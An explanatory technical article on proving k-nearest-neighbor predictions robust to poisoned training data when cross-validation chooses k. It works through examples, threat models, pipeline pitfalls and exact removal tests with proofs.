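# Certifying k-nearest-neighbor predictions against poisoned training data when cross-validation chooses k

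## How a distant training point can change a nearest-neighbor prediction

A k-nearest-neighbor classifier predicts the label of a new input from the labeled examples closest to it. Each example, or training point, pairs a list of numbers describing some object (the measurements of a flower, the pixels of a scanned digit) with a label (the species, the digit). The classifier measures the distance from the input to every training point, usually the straight-line distance, and returns the most common label among the k nearest. Fix and Hodges proposed the rule in 1951. In *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, Li, Wang and Wang (2023) list video recommendation, document categorization and anomaly detection among the method's current uses, and attribute its popularity to how little computation training requires.

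With only two labels, written 0 and 1, the vote has a compact form. Celisse and Mary-Huard (2015), in *Theoretical analysis of cross-validation for estimating the risk of the k-Nearest Neighbor*, take the average label of the k nearest points,

(Y₍₁₎ + Y₍₂₎ + … + Y₍ₖ₎) / k,

and predict 1 if it exceeds 0.5, 0 if it falls short, and the result of a coin toss if it equals 0.5 exactly. An odd k rules out the coin toss when there are two labels. Ties in distance are harder to avoid: two training points with different labels may lie equally far from the input when there is room for only one of them among the k. The documentation of scikit-learn's *KNeighborsClassifier*, the version of the method in a popular Python library, warns that the result then depends on the order of the training data.

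Someone, or something, also has to choose k. A small k lets one odd point settle the answer, and a large k drowns out local detail, so the best value varies from one dataset to the next. The usual way to find it is p-fold cross-validation, which scores each candidate value on training points held back for the purpose:

1. Divide the training set at random into p groups of about equal size, called folds.
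2. Take one candidate value of k. For each fold in turn, classify every point in it by its k nearest neighbors in the other p − 1 folds, and record the share that come out wrong.
3. Average the p shares. The result is the error of that candidate.
4. Do the same for every other candidate value, and keep the k with the smallest error.

Here k is the number of neighbors and p is the number of folds, although scikit-learn's user guide page *Cross-validation* uses k for the number of folds. If p equals the number of training points, each fold holds a single point, and the procedure is called leave-one-out. The guide generally recommends 5 or 10 folds instead, because leave-one-out often gives a high-variance estimate of the error. In their experiments, Li and colleagues used 10 folds and tried values of k from 1 to a tenth of the size of the training set.

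The training set supplies both the neighbors that vote on the input and the test cases that cross-validation uses to choose k. Anyone who can add points to it can influence the vote and the choice of k.

### Direct and indirect influence

Adding points to a training set is one form of data poisoning. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *data poisoning* in its glossary as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Attackers can get this control when people crowdsource data or collect it from online repositories, and they may need to poison only a small share of it. *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022) cites an attack on a face-recognition network that succeeded 97% of the time with less than 0.2% of the data poisoned.

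Planted points have direct influence on a nearest-neighbor prediction when they change the label by being among the input's neighbors. Suppose k is 3 and the three nearest clean points are labeled star, star and triangle. If an attacker plants a triangle close enough to the input to displace one of the stars, the majority becomes triangle. This is the obvious attack, and the evidence of it, the planted triangle, is among the input's neighbors.

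Poisoned training points can change a prediction indirectly, however far they are from the test point, by changing the k that cross-validation selects. For example, if they change k from 3 to 5, two more neighbors vote, and those two may reverse the prediction even if both are unpoisoned.

When k is fixed, a proof that a prediction is safe can ignore training points far from the input, because only nearby points can affect the vote. But if cross-validation chooses k, the proof has to account for every training point, because each one is used in cross-validation and could change k.

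### Twelve points on a line

Indirect influence can be shown with a small example that can be checked by hand. Twelve training points lie on a line. Eight have label A: −49.2, −4.3, −3.1, −2, 100, 101.1, 102.8 and 104. Four have label B: −51.1, −50, 1 and 102. The input is at 0, the candidate values of k are 1 and 3, and cross-validation leaves out one point at a time.

The two candidate values of k give different labels for the input. Its nearest training point is the B at 1, so k = 1 gives B. The next two are the A's at −2 and −3.1, so k = 3 gives A by two votes to one. Cross-validation's choice of k therefore determines the prediction. The table gives the outcome for each left-out point, first with all twelve points and then without the point at 102.

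| Left-out point | Label | k = 1, all 12 | k = 3, all 12 | k = 1, without 102 | k = 3, without 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −51.1 | B | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| −50 | B | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| −49.2 | A | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| −4.3 | A | right | right | right | right |
| −3.1 | A | right | right | right | right |
| −2 | A | right | right | right | right |
| 1 | B | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
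| 100 | A | right | right | right | right |
| 101.1 | A | wrong | right | right | right |
| 102 | B | wrong | wrong | – | – |
| 102.8 | A | wrong | right | right | right |
| 104 | A | right | right | right | right |
| **Error** | | **6/12** | **5/12** | **3/11** | **4/11** |

In the row for 101.1, the nearest neighbor is the B at 102, which is 0.9 away, so k = 1 gives the wrong label. With k = 3, the A's at 100 and 102.8 outvote the B, so the label is correct. The same happens at 102.8.

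With all twelve points, k = 3 makes five errors and k = 1 makes six, so cross-validation selects k = 3 and the input gets label A. Removing the point at 102 eliminates three of the errors for k = 1: the one on 102 itself and the two on neighbors that were misclassified because 102 was their nearest point. For k = 3, it eliminates only the error on 102 itself, because the surrounding A's already outvoted that point when its neighbors were classified. Now k = 1 makes three errors and k = 3 makes four, so cross-validation selects k = 1 and the input gets label B.

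Suppose an attacker planted the point at 102. It is farther from the input than all but two of the other training points, and it has no vote on the input under either value of k. Its label is B, yet adding it changes the prediction from B to A. An auditor who searched for suspicious points labeled A near 0 would miss it.

Readers can reproduce the table in Python with scikit-learn. Calling the fitted classifier's score method with no test inputs runs leave-one-out cross-validation and returns the accuracy, which is one minus the error.

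A check that took k = 3 as given would pass this prediction against one planted point, because at least two of the three nearest remaining points have label A whichever single point is removed. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that the majority vote by itself provides guarantees against poisoning, but their method requires the user to supply k. Li and colleagues call that approach unsound for a system that tunes k on the poisoned data. The twelve points show the problem, since the vote at k = 3 is stable but the planted point caused cross-validation to choose k = 3.

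### What robustness means here

The definition of data-poisoning robustness now in use comes from *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019), which states it for any learning algorithm. Li, Wang and Wang (2022) took up the problem for nearest neighbors in *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning*, and their 2023 paper states the same definition.

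Call the data as received the observed training set, T. It may already contain planted points, and nobody knows which they are. What the user does assume is a poisoning budget, n, the largest number of points that could be planted. A removal set is a group of at most n points taken out of T. Each removal set leaves behind one dataset that might be the clean one, and together these possible clean datasets form the collection

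Δₙ(T) = { T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n },

where T \ T′ means the points of T that are missing from T′ and the bars count them. Let L stand for the whole learning procedure, so that L(T) is the classifier it produces from T and L(T)(x) is the label this classifier gives to the input x. The prediction for x is n-poisoning robust if and only if

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δₙ(T).

The definition requires the label to stay the same whenever at most n points are removed. For a nearest-neighbor classifier, L includes the cross-validation, so each T′ gets its own k and the definition covers indirect influence. In the twelve-point example, removing only 102 from T gives L(T′)(x) = B, while L(T)(x) = A, so the prediction is not 1-poisoning robust.

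The formula removes points because T already contains any that the attacker added, and we want to know what the classifier would have predicted without them. If the attacker added at most n points, the clean dataset is in Δₙ(T), so robustness guarantees that training on it would have given the same label. Δₙ(T) also includes T itself, which covers the case where nobody added any points.

A prediction that is robust for a budget of n is also robust for every smaller budget, since Δₙ(T) contains all the datasets that the smaller budget allows. The formula does not use the true label of x. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, because users seldom know the true label of a new input. But it also means that a robust prediction can be wrong. For example, an input deep in a cluster of unpoisoned points from another class will get the wrong label from every possible clean dataset.

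Drews and colleagues assume that L is deterministic, meaning that the same data always yield the same classifier. Nearest neighbors requires a similar assumption. If each T′ were randomly divided into new folds, the selected k could change because of the new division rather than the poisoning, so the analysis keeps each remaining point in its original fold.

### Certified, falsified, unknown

A program that checks whether a prediction is robust can return one of three verdicts. *Certified* means the program has proved the prediction n-poisoning robust. *Falsified* means it has found a removal set that changes the label, such as the set containing only the point at 102. *Unknown* means it has done neither.

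A falsified verdict comes with a list of training points whose removal changes the predicted label, and anyone can check it by removing those points and rerunning cross-validation. This check shows that the label depends on those points, but it doesn't show whether anyone planted them. A certified verdict can't be checked this way because it covers every removal set, so users have to trust the reasoning behind it. Certifiers are therefore described as sound if they never certify a non-robust prediction, complete if they certify every robust one, and exact if they do both.

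A certifier can trivially be sound by always answering "unknown", or complete by certifying everything. Practical certifiers stay sound but give up some completeness for speed. Antidote, the tool that Drews and colleagues built for decision trees, is in their words "sound but necessarily incomplete": its proofs hold, but it cannot prove every robust prediction robust. When a tool that only certifies fails to find a proof, the user cannot tell whether the prediction is fragile or the method is too weak. In 2023, Li and colleagues set out to solve this problem for nearest neighbors by adding a search for sets of training points whose removal changes the label.

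### Trying every removal set

Li and colleagues use a baseline that follows directly from the definition. It runs cross-validation on T to get k and predicts the input's label y. Then, for each dataset T′ in Δₙ(T), it runs cross-validation again to get a possibly different k′ and predicts the label y′. If y′ differs from y, it stops and returns falsified, with the points missing from T′ as evidence. If no dataset changes the label, it returns certified. Given unlimited time, this enumeration is exact and never returns unknown. With a time limit, it remains sound but returns unknown for any prediction it hasn't finished checking.

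With n = 1, there are twelve removal sets for the twelve points. For ten of them, cross-validation still chooses k = 3 and the input keeps label A. Removing 102 changes the label to B, as shown above. The remaining case is the removal of the A at −49.2, where the label depends on the tie rule. Without that point, the two B's at −51.1 and −50 become each other's nearest neighbors. For k = 1, this corrects the error on −50 and the error on −49.2 is removed with the point, so the number of errors falls from six to four. For k = 3, only the error on −49.2 is removed, so the number falls from five to four. Both values of k then have an error rate of 4/11. Breaking the tie in favor of the smaller k changes the label to B, which makes the removal of −49.2 a second counterexample, while favoring the larger k leaves the label at A.

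Twelve reruns are nothing, but the number grows very fast. A training set of |T| points has

C(|T|, 1) + C(|T|, 2) + … + C(|T|, n)

non-empty removal sets, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of m. Drews and colleagues give the case of 13 points and a budget of 2, which already means training 92 trees: 78 with two points missing, 13 with one missing, and one on the full data. For 1,000 points and a budget of 10 the count is about 10²³.

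The datasets in the nearest-neighbor experiments span a similar range. The smallest is Iris, a set of flower measurements with 135 training points. Removing up to n = 3 points allows 135 single points, 9,045 pairs and 400,995 triples, or 410,175 removal sets in all. A computer can enumerate that many sets, but each requires a new cross-validation, and most of the Iris inputs did not finish within the limit of two hours per input. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training points. With n = 180, or 0.3% of the data, there are about 4.5 × 10⁵³⁰ removal sets. Sets of exactly 180 points make up more than 99% of that total, so skipping the smaller ones would barely reduce the count.

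The enumeration also repeats cross-validation for each removal set, and cross-validation is slow. It classifies every training point once for every candidate value of k, which for MNIST with candidates from 1 to 6,000 comes to 360 million classifications. Li and colleagues report that selecting k on this dataset may take 30 minutes, while predicting the label of one input takes less than a minute.

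Faster hardware will not make 10⁵³⁰ rounds feasible, but a better method can avoid some of the work. Li and colleagues identify three sources of waste in the enumeration. First, many inputs lie in a region where nearly all the training points share one label, so no removal within the budget could change the vote at any candidate value of k, yet the enumeration still goes through every set before certifying them. Second, when a prediction is not robust, the vast majority of removal sets typically leave its label unchanged, and the enumeration has no way to check first the sets most likely to change it. Third, a removal set is usually tiny compared with the training set, so most points keep the same neighbors after the removal, but the baseline still reclassifies all of them from scratch.

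## Settling the threat model and the training pipeline first

The definition of n-poisoning robustness requires the user to specify the collection of datasets that might be the clean one and the learning procedure L that produces a label from each one. If the true clean dataset is missing from the collection, or the deployed system trains differently from L, a correct proof can certify a prediction that the attacker did change.

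### Looking back from observed data or ahead from clean data

Removal analysis works backward from T to every dataset that, as Drews and colleagues put it, the attacker could have started from. It suits someone who collected data from the web and wants to know whether to trust a label.

Jia and colleagues work forward. They start from a clean dataset D and look for a label that stays the same on every dataset D* that an attacker could make from it by adding, removing or modifying points. This suits someone who holds vetted data and is about to open it to outside contributions. They measure the attack by its poisoning size,

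S(D, D*) = max{|D*|, |D|} − |D* ∩ D|,

which is the number of points added or the number removed, whichever is larger. Modifying a point counts once, since it removes one point and adds another. An attacker who plants five points and deletes two has a poisoning size of five.

If an attacker may have added points to a training set, the possible clean datasets form a finite list, because each comes from removing some of the points. The possible poisoned versions of a clean dataset usually don't, because a new point can go anywhere. Even when the number of possible points is finite, it can be huge. A 28-by-28 grayscale image with 256 brightness levels and one of ten labels can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁹ values. With k = 1, an attacker who knows the input can place a wrongly labeled point on top of it to change its prediction. But *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) proves that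 computing an optimal insertion attack on the classifier is NP-hard (no known method solves every case in reasonable time), even for k = 1 and a single inserted point.

### Deletions, modifications and flipped labels

Removal analysis covers attackers who only added points. If the attacker also deleted points, the clean dataset contains points that are not in T, and removing more points from T cannot recover them.

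For example, suppose k = 1 is the only candidate value and the input is at 0. The clean data are a B at 0.5 and A's at 1, 2 and 3, so the prediction on the clean data is B. The attacker deletes the B. Every remaining training point has label A, so the prediction is A and stays A if any two of them are removed. A checker will certify it for n = 2, and the proof is valid for Δ₂(T), but the clean dataset isn't in Δ₂(T). The same problem occurs if the attacker moves the B to 50 instead of deleting it.

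Flipped labels need their own analysis too. Suppose k is fixed at 3 and the input's neighbors, from nearest to farthest, have labels A, A, B, A, A. The prediction is A, and removing any one point leaves at least two A's among the nearest three. But if the attacker changed the second neighbor's label from B to A, the vote on clean data was two to one for B. Removing a mislabeled point takes away one vote for A, while correcting its label also adds a vote for B.

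Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, define the collection of possible clean datasets for this case. They flip back up to n labels in every possible way, which with q different labels gives

C(|T|, 1)(q − 1) + C(|T|, 2)(q − 1)² + … + C(|T|, n)(q − 1)ⁿ

datasets. With two labels this matches the number of non-empty removal sets. With the ten labels of MNIST and n = 180 it comes to about 2.6 × 10⁷⁰², against 4.5 × 10⁵³⁰ for removals. Flips do leave every distance unchanged, so each point keeps the same neighbors and only their votes differ.

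The table lists the options for a budget of n. The attack types follow *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021), where the attacker can also put the resulting data in any order.

| Attack | Observed data T known, attack in the past | Clean data D known, attack in the future |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Remove up to n points from T: C(\|T\|, 0) + … + C(\|T\|, n) datasets | Add up to n arbitrary points to D: no finite number |
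| Deletion | Add up to n unknown points to T: no finite number | Remove up to n points from D: C(\|D\|, 0) + … + C(\|D\|, n) datasets |
| Modification | Replace up to n points of T with unknown originals: no finite number | Replace up to n points of D: no finite number |
| Label flips | Change up to n labels in T: the sum above, plus T itself | Change up to n labels in D: the same sum, plus D itself |

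("No finite number" assumes that features are real numbers.)

Removal analysis covers past insertions when run on observed data and future deletions when run on clean data. Label-flip analysis works in both directions because one flip can undo another.

The test of Jia and colleagues applies to the remaining cells. It compares the gap between the top two labels' votes with the budget. They state it for clean data, but poisoning size is symmetric, meaning D is as far from D* as D* is from D. If the test passes on the observed data with a budget of n, it therefore also covers every clean dataset within that distance, including those with points the user has never seen. However, k must be fixed without consulting the poisoned data. A user who tunes k by cross-validation and suspects deletions can't rely on this test or on removal analysis.

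Other work limits how far a point can move as well as how many points can change. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) separates bounded changes to features or labels from arbitrary replacement. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of corrupted training points, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. Its attacker can't insert or delete points. Its guarantee applies to a classifier that averages predictions over randomly sampled and noised copies of the data, so it doesn't carry over to an ordinary nearest-neighbor vote.

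### Inputs that carry a backdoor trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that share a mark, called a trigger, and a chosen label. The model then gives the attacker's label to inputs with the trigger and labels other inputs as usual. Jia and colleagues used as the trigger a white square in the bottom right corner of the image, 5 by 5 pixels for MNIST and 10 by 10 for CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs.

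The definition of robustness already covers this, because it fixes an input x, with or without a trigger, and varies the training data. Suppose someone submits an image with the white square, and the classifier gives it the attacker's label only because of at most n planted examples. Removing those examples changes the label, so the prediction isn't n-poisoning robust and a sound checker won't certify it. If the checker does certify the prediction, a classifier trained on the clean data would have given the marked image the same label.

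The check has to run on the marked image. A certificate for the unmarked version doesn't transfer, because adding the square moves the image relative to the training points and may give it different neighbors. Rose and Oprea's limit on changes to the test input is meant to address this. One certificate covers every version of the input within a given distance, so the user doesn't need to have seen the trigger.

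The certificate also doesn't rule out that the trigger square itself misleads a clean classifier. Jia and colleagues found little sign of this in their tests. At a given poisoning size, nearest neighbors had similar certified accuracy (the share of test inputs provably classified correctly) with and without the trigger, which they attribute to the trigger not affecting a clean classifier's predicted label.

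Whether removal analysis covers the attack also depends on how the marked examples got into the training set. It covers an attacker who added marked copies of existing images, but not one who overwrote the originals with marked copies, because that is a modification.

### Keeping each point in its fold

The 2023 search algorithm of Li and colleagues keeps every remaining point in its original fold, so its certificate compares the prediction on T only with predictions from smaller datasets divided the same way.

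An ordinary training script may not preserve that division. Suppose a script splits twelve rows into three consecutive folds, 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. If row 1 is deleted and the script splits the remaining eleven rows again, the folds become 2–5, 6–9 and 10–12. Rows 5 and 9 are unmodified but have changed folds, which can change their cross-validation results and the selected k. Shuffling with a fixed random seed doesn't solve this, because the same seed generally arranges eleven rows differently from twelve.

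Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks on a learner whose randomness is fixed from attacks on one that draws fresh randomness when it retrains. Their certificates, like those of Li and colleagues, apply to the fixed case. If the user retrains with new random folds, the earlier certificate no longer applies, even if the data are the same.

One remedy is to store a fold number with each point when it arrives. Another is to compute the fold number from the point itself with a hash function, which always turns the same data into the same random-looking number. The fold number is the remainder when the hash of the point's features and label is divided by p, so it does not depend on other points or the row order. Gao and colleagues use hashing in one of their learners for a similar reason, since their attacker may reorder the data. With hashing, the folds will be only roughly equal in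 size, and exact duplicates will always share a fold.

A removal set can also empty a fold. In leave-one-out, every removal does this, since each fold holds one point. L must then average over only the nonempty folds, as in the twelve-point example, where the divisor was 11.

### Breaking ties the same way every time

In k-nearest-neighbor prediction, ties can occur between two training points equally far from the input, two labels with equally many votes, or two values of k with the same cross-validation error. If the pipeline breaks any of these ties at random, the predicted label can change between two runs on the same data.

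Jia and colleagues break distance ties by ranking the training points and preferring the one with the higher rank. The ranking of clean points must not depend on the poisoned ones, so they suggest ranking by a cryptographic hash of each point's features and label. They name SHA-1 as an example, but researchers have been able to construct SHA-1 collisions since 2017, so SHA-256 is a better choice against an attacker who designs the points. In their experiments, they ranked by row index for simplicity. That works for removals, because the remaining rows keep their relative order, but an attacker who can reorder the file could change a prediction without adding any points.

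Jia and colleagues also rank the labels to break ties, and the ranking can determine whether a prediction is certified. Suppose k = 4 and the vote is three to one for label a over label b. If an attacker replaces one a with a b, the vote becomes two to two, and the prediction survives only if a ranks higher.

Ties between values of k are easy to overlook. The pseudocode of Li and colleagues selects the k with the smallest error but gives no rule for breaking ties. In the twelve-point example, removing the A at −49.2 makes k = 1 and k = 3 tie at an error of 4/11, so the tie-breaking rule decides the label. If the owner of the data could vouch for the other eleven points, the verdict for n = 1 would depend entirely on this rule. A checker that prefers the larger k would then certify the prediction, even though a deployed system that prefers the smaller k would predict a different label with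 the A at −49.2 removed.

Rounding can break such ties unnoticed. Fold errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0 have the same average as 0.3, 0 and 0, but in double-precision arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. Comparing errors as exact fractions avoids the problem.

A checker can also work without a tie-breaking rule by covering every possible outcome of a tie. Drews and colleagues do this for decision trees by keeping all the equally good splits. A certificate then holds whichever rule the deployed system uses, but the checker will certify fewer predictions.

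### Scaling and feature extraction

Many pipelines rescale the features before measuring distances so that features with a large numeric range don't dominate. If they compute the scaling from the training data, one poisoned point can change every distance.

Suppose the pipeline divides each feature by its range, k = 1 is the only candidate value, and the input is at (0, 0). The clean data are an A at (1, 0) and B's at (0, 2), (0, 3) and (10, 10). Both features range from 0 to 10, so after scaling the A is 0.1 away from the input and the nearest B is 0.2 away, which makes the clean label A.

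Now an attacker plants an A at (10, 100). The second feature then ranges from 0 to 100, so scaling moves the two nearest B's to distances of 0.02 and 0.03 while the old A stays at 0.1, and the prediction becomes B. A checker that receives the scaled points will certify this prediction for n = 1, since removing either B leaves the other nearest. The checker can remove the planted point, but the remaining points keep the scaling it caused.

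The certificate is valid for the scaled feature values that the checker received, so the scaling must not depend on the suspect data. Users can take the scaling constants from known limits, such as 0 to 255 for pixels, or compute them on a trusted sample. It would also be correct to include the scaling in L and recompute it for each removal set. Plain enumeration can do this, but the faster methods can't because they need the distances between the remaining points to stay the same.

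The same goes for software that converts raw images into features. Jia and colleagues mostly used histograms of oriented gradients, a fixed recipe that summarizes the edges in each image separately, because a pretrained model might itself be poisoned. In a further test they used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and assumed that it was clean. With CLIP, the certified accuracy of nearest neighbors on CIFAR10 rose by 43.0% at 500 poisoned points, but this gain depends on an assumption that a nearest-neighbor check can't test.

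Automatic data cleaning can let an attacker in effect delete clean points. A rule Wilson proposed in 1972 discards any training point whose label differs from the majority of its three nearest neighbors, so a few planted points can make it discard a clean one. If T is the dataset after cleaning, removal analysis doesn't cover this deletion. T should therefore be the data before cleaning, with the cleaning counted as part of L.

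### Choosing the poisoning budget

None of these methods estimates n. Li and colleagues describe a user who is "confident" that the number of poisoned points stays below n. This held in their experiments because they inserted a random number of altered copies, never more than n. They set n at 2% of the training data for the smallest dataset, 1% for the medium ones and 0.3% for the two largest, based on dataset size rather than an estimate of how many points an attacker could poison.

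Outside an experiment, records of where the data came from are a better basis for choosing n. If a site accepts at most 20 examples per account and its owner assumes that at most three accounts are hostile, n is 60. Points from a source the attacker couldn't reach need not be in any removal set, which leaves fewer possible datasets.

An audit can also support a budget, but only if the auditors can recognize planted points, and skillfully planted ones may look ordinary. If the auditors inspect about 1,000 randomly chosen points and find none planted, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of the data is planted, or fewer than 180 points in a set of 60,000. For a bound of 1%, they need to inspect only about 300.

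A prediction also cannot be robust once n reaches the number of training points with the predicted label, because all of them can then be removed and the label must change. The Digits dataset of handwritten digits has 1,617 training points in ten classes, so at least one class has no more than 161. With a budget of 10% of the data, no prediction of that class can be robust.

A user who can't justify a single n can find the largest n that the checker will certify and compare it with what an attacker might plausibly do. Gao and colleagues build this into their definition of a certifying predictor, which returns a budget with each label. It helps to check whether a reported budget is the largest that leaves the label unchanged or the smallest that changes it, because the two differ by one.

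### Choosing the candidate values

The list of candidate values is part of L and should be the same for every removal set. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the list runs up to a tenth of the size of the data. A script that recalculated this limit after removing 180 points from MNIST would stop at 5,982 instead of 6,000, leaving out 18 values of k that were available on T. The 2023 algorithm avoids this by reusing the list it made for T. The deployed system should do the same, preferably by storing the list as constants.

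Removals also limit the largest candidate k, because cross-validation needs at least k points outside the fold being tested, even after n of those points are removed. Li and colleagues, in their work on flipped labels, allow k to be as large as the number of points outside a fold. That works for flips, which leave the number of points unchanged, but not for removals.

A longer list gives the attacker more values of k to target, and a certificate has to hold at every value the attacker could make cross-validation choose. A single candidate removes indirect influence but may suit the data badly. A short list is a compromise, such as 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which Li and colleagues use as an illustration in their 2022 slides. Whatever its length, the user should fix the list L before looking at T, because the certificate takes L as given. An analyst who tries several lists on the poisoned data and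 keeps the most accurate one lets the attacker influence L.

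## Checking a prediction when k is fixed

If the user fixes k in advance, say at 5, instead of running cross-validation, planted points can change a prediction only by direct influence. A certifier can then check n-poisoning robustness by counting labels near the input. This check doesn't cover indirect influence, but the certifier can still use it as one step when cross-validation chooses k, by running it at every k that cross-validation might select.

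### The removal test

Li and colleagues build their 2023 certifier on the following test:

1. Find the k training points nearest to the input and take their majority label, y. This is the prediction.
2. Extend the list to the k + n nearest points.
3. Delete n points labeled y from the extended list, or all of them if there are fewer than n.
4. Count the labels of the remaining points. If y still wins, the prediction is robust for this k. If another label wins, it isn't.

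The test assumes that T has at least k + n points, that each neighbor has one vote, and that fixed rules settle ties.

For example, let k = 5 and let the labels of the eleven nearest points, from nearest to farthest, be A A B A A A A B B B B. The first five give A four votes to one. To test a budget of n = 3, take the first eight points, which are six A's and two B's, and delete three A's. That leaves three A's and two B's, so A still wins and no three removals can change the prediction. For n = 4, the first nine points are six A's and three B's. Deleting four A's leaves two A's and three B's, so B wins.

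| Removals | Points considered | A's and B's among them | Vote after deleting A's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 and 1 | 4 to 1 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 5 and 1 | 4 to 1 | A |
| 2 | 7 | 6 and 1 | 4 to 1 | A |
| 3 | 8 | 6 and 2 | 3 to 2 | A |
| 4 | 9 | 6 and 3 | 2 to 3 | B |
| 5 | 10 | 6 and 4 | 1 to 4 | B |

Each removal deletes one more A and brings a new neighbor into the vote. If the new neighbor is an A, it replaces the deleted one and the vote count doesn't change, as in the first two removals. If it is a B, A loses a vote and B gains one.

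### Why the test is exact

Write N(m) for the m training points nearest to the input, and c(y, m) for the number of them with label y. The test passes if

c(y, k + n) − n > c(b, k + n) for every other label b,

or if the two sides are equal and y ranks above b.

To show that the test is sound, take any removal set of at most n points. At least k of the points in N(k + n) remain, so the k voters after the removal all come from N(k + n). The other n points in N(k + n) don't vote, because they were removed or are too far away. At most n of these have label y, so y gets at least c(y, k + n) − n votes. A rival label b gets at most c(b, k + n) votes. If the test passes, y therefore wins after every removal of at most n points.

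To prove completeness, we need to show that the prediction can change whenever the test fails. Suppose N(k + n) has at least n points labeled y. Deleting any n of those points from T leaves exactly k points of N(k + n), which are now the input's k nearest neighbors. The test counted the labels of these same k points. If y loses that count, the classifier trained on the smaller dataset returns another label, so the deleted points are a counterexample.

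If N(k + n) has fewer than n points labeled y, deleting all of those points leaves more than k points, none labeled y. The k nearest of these give y no votes, so another label wins after fewer than n removals. A program that stores the label counts doesn't need a special case for this, because subtracting n from the count for y makes it negative, so y loses.

The test is therefore exact for a fixed k. Li and colleagues describe their certifier's first step as sound but incomplete. The incompleteness comes from combining the results for several values of k.

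The test is fast because only the label counts matter. In the example with n = 3, there are 92 ways to remove one to three of the eight nearest points, but they produce only eight combinations of deleted A's and B's. Li and colleagues call these combinations removal strategies. The test needs to check only one strategy, deleting three A's, because it is the worst for A.

The paper's pseudocode for this test takes y from the k + n nearest points, while its text takes y from the k nearest. Both versions give the same result. If the majority label of N(k + n) still wins after losing n votes, it wins among any k of those points, including the k nearest, so it is also the predicted label. Conversely, if the predicted label passes the test, it must also have the most votes in N(k + n).

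### Finding the minimum flipping removal

The minimum flipping removal is the smallest number of points whose removal changes the label at a given k. In the example, it is four. This number is more informative than a single test because the prediction is robust exactly when the budget is below it.

This requires the test to be monotone, meaning that if i removals can change the label, so can any larger number j. Li and colleagues prove this by construction. Suppose deleting a set S of i points from N(k + i) leaves k neighbors whose vote gives a different label. Now take N(k + j), and delete S together with the j − i points that are in N(k + j) but not in N(k + i). The same k neighbors remain, so the vote gives the same changed label.

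Monotonicity makes a binary search possible. For a budget of n:

1. Start with the range from 0 to n + 1, where n + 1 means that no removal within the budget changes the label.
2. Run the removal test at the middle of the range, rounding down.
3. If the label changes, keep the lower part of the range, including the middle. If it doesn't, keep the part above the middle.
4. Repeat until one number is left.

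In the example with n = 5, the range starts as 0 to 6. The test at 3 leaves the label as A, so the range becomes 4 to 6. The tests at 5 and then 4 both change the label, so the answer is 4.

For MNIST with n = 180, Li and colleagues count eight checks instead of 180 and put the speedup at more than 20 times. Scanning upward from one removal also takes little computation if the program updates the vote as in the table, since each step changes at most two counts. With either method, computing the distances to the training points takes most of the work.

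With two labels and an odd k, no search is necessary. The prediction changes once the other label has (k + 1)/2 of the k votes. If the (k + 1)/2-th closest point with that label is the p-th nearest point overall, then p − k closer points must be removed to bring it into the k nearest, so the minimum flipping removal is p − k. In the example, k = 5 and the third B is the ninth nearest point, so the minimum is 9 − 5 = 4.

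The minimum number of removals needed to flip a prediction can depend on how ties are broken. In an example from Li and colleagues, k is 2 and the five nearest points, in order of distance, are star, star, triangle, triangle, star. They report a minimum of one removal. Removing one star leaves a star and a triangle as the two nearest points, so this is correct only if triangle wins the tie. If star wins, two removals are needed.

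### The vote gap and arbitrary changes

The removal test covers an attacker who added points to the data. Jia and colleagues give a certificate for an attacker who may also delete and modify points, and may place new ones anywhere. Let a be the predicted label, with sₐ votes among the k nearest neighbors, and let b be the runner-up, with s_b votes. The prediction stays a on every dataset within a poisoning size of

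e* = ⌈(sₐ − s_b + I(a > b)) / 2⌉ − 1.

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The tie term I(a > b) is 1 if a ranks above b and so wins a tie, and 0 otherwise.

The proof relies on the fact that a poisoning of size e can replace at most e of the k voters. A voter loses its place if the attacker deletes it or if closer points push it out. If no voter is pushed out, the attacker must have deleted every lost voter, so at most e are lost. If some are pushed out, every replacement must be an inserted point, because the original points outside the k voters are farther away than the voters that were pushed out. The attacker inserts at most e points, so at most e voters change.

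Replacing e voters lowers the count for a by at most e and raises the count for b by at most e, so the gap shrinks by at most 2e. If e is at most e*, the gap stays positive, or it reaches zero and a wins the tie.

In the example, A has four votes and B has one. The gap is 3, and e* is 1 with or without the tie term. The certificate therefore guarantees the prediction against only one change, although the prediction can withstand three removals. No proof could guarantee it against two changes of any kind, because an attacker can add two B's at the same point as the input. These push out the fourth and fifth neighbors, which are both A's, and B wins by three votes to two.

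No larger guarantee is possible against an attacker who can change labels. Relabeling e* + 1 of the voters from a to b always changes the prediction, because b then has enough votes to beat a under the tie rule.

With k = 1, the formula gives e* = 0 for every input. The predicted label leads by only one vote, and one well-placed new point can replace the only voter. The removal test can still certify such a prediction. For instance, if the four nearest points are all labeled A, an A will remain nearest after any three removals.

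The next table applies both methods to the same eleven labels at different values of k. The prediction is A each time.

| k | Vote | Most removals A can withstand | Most arbitrary changes A can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 3 | 1 |
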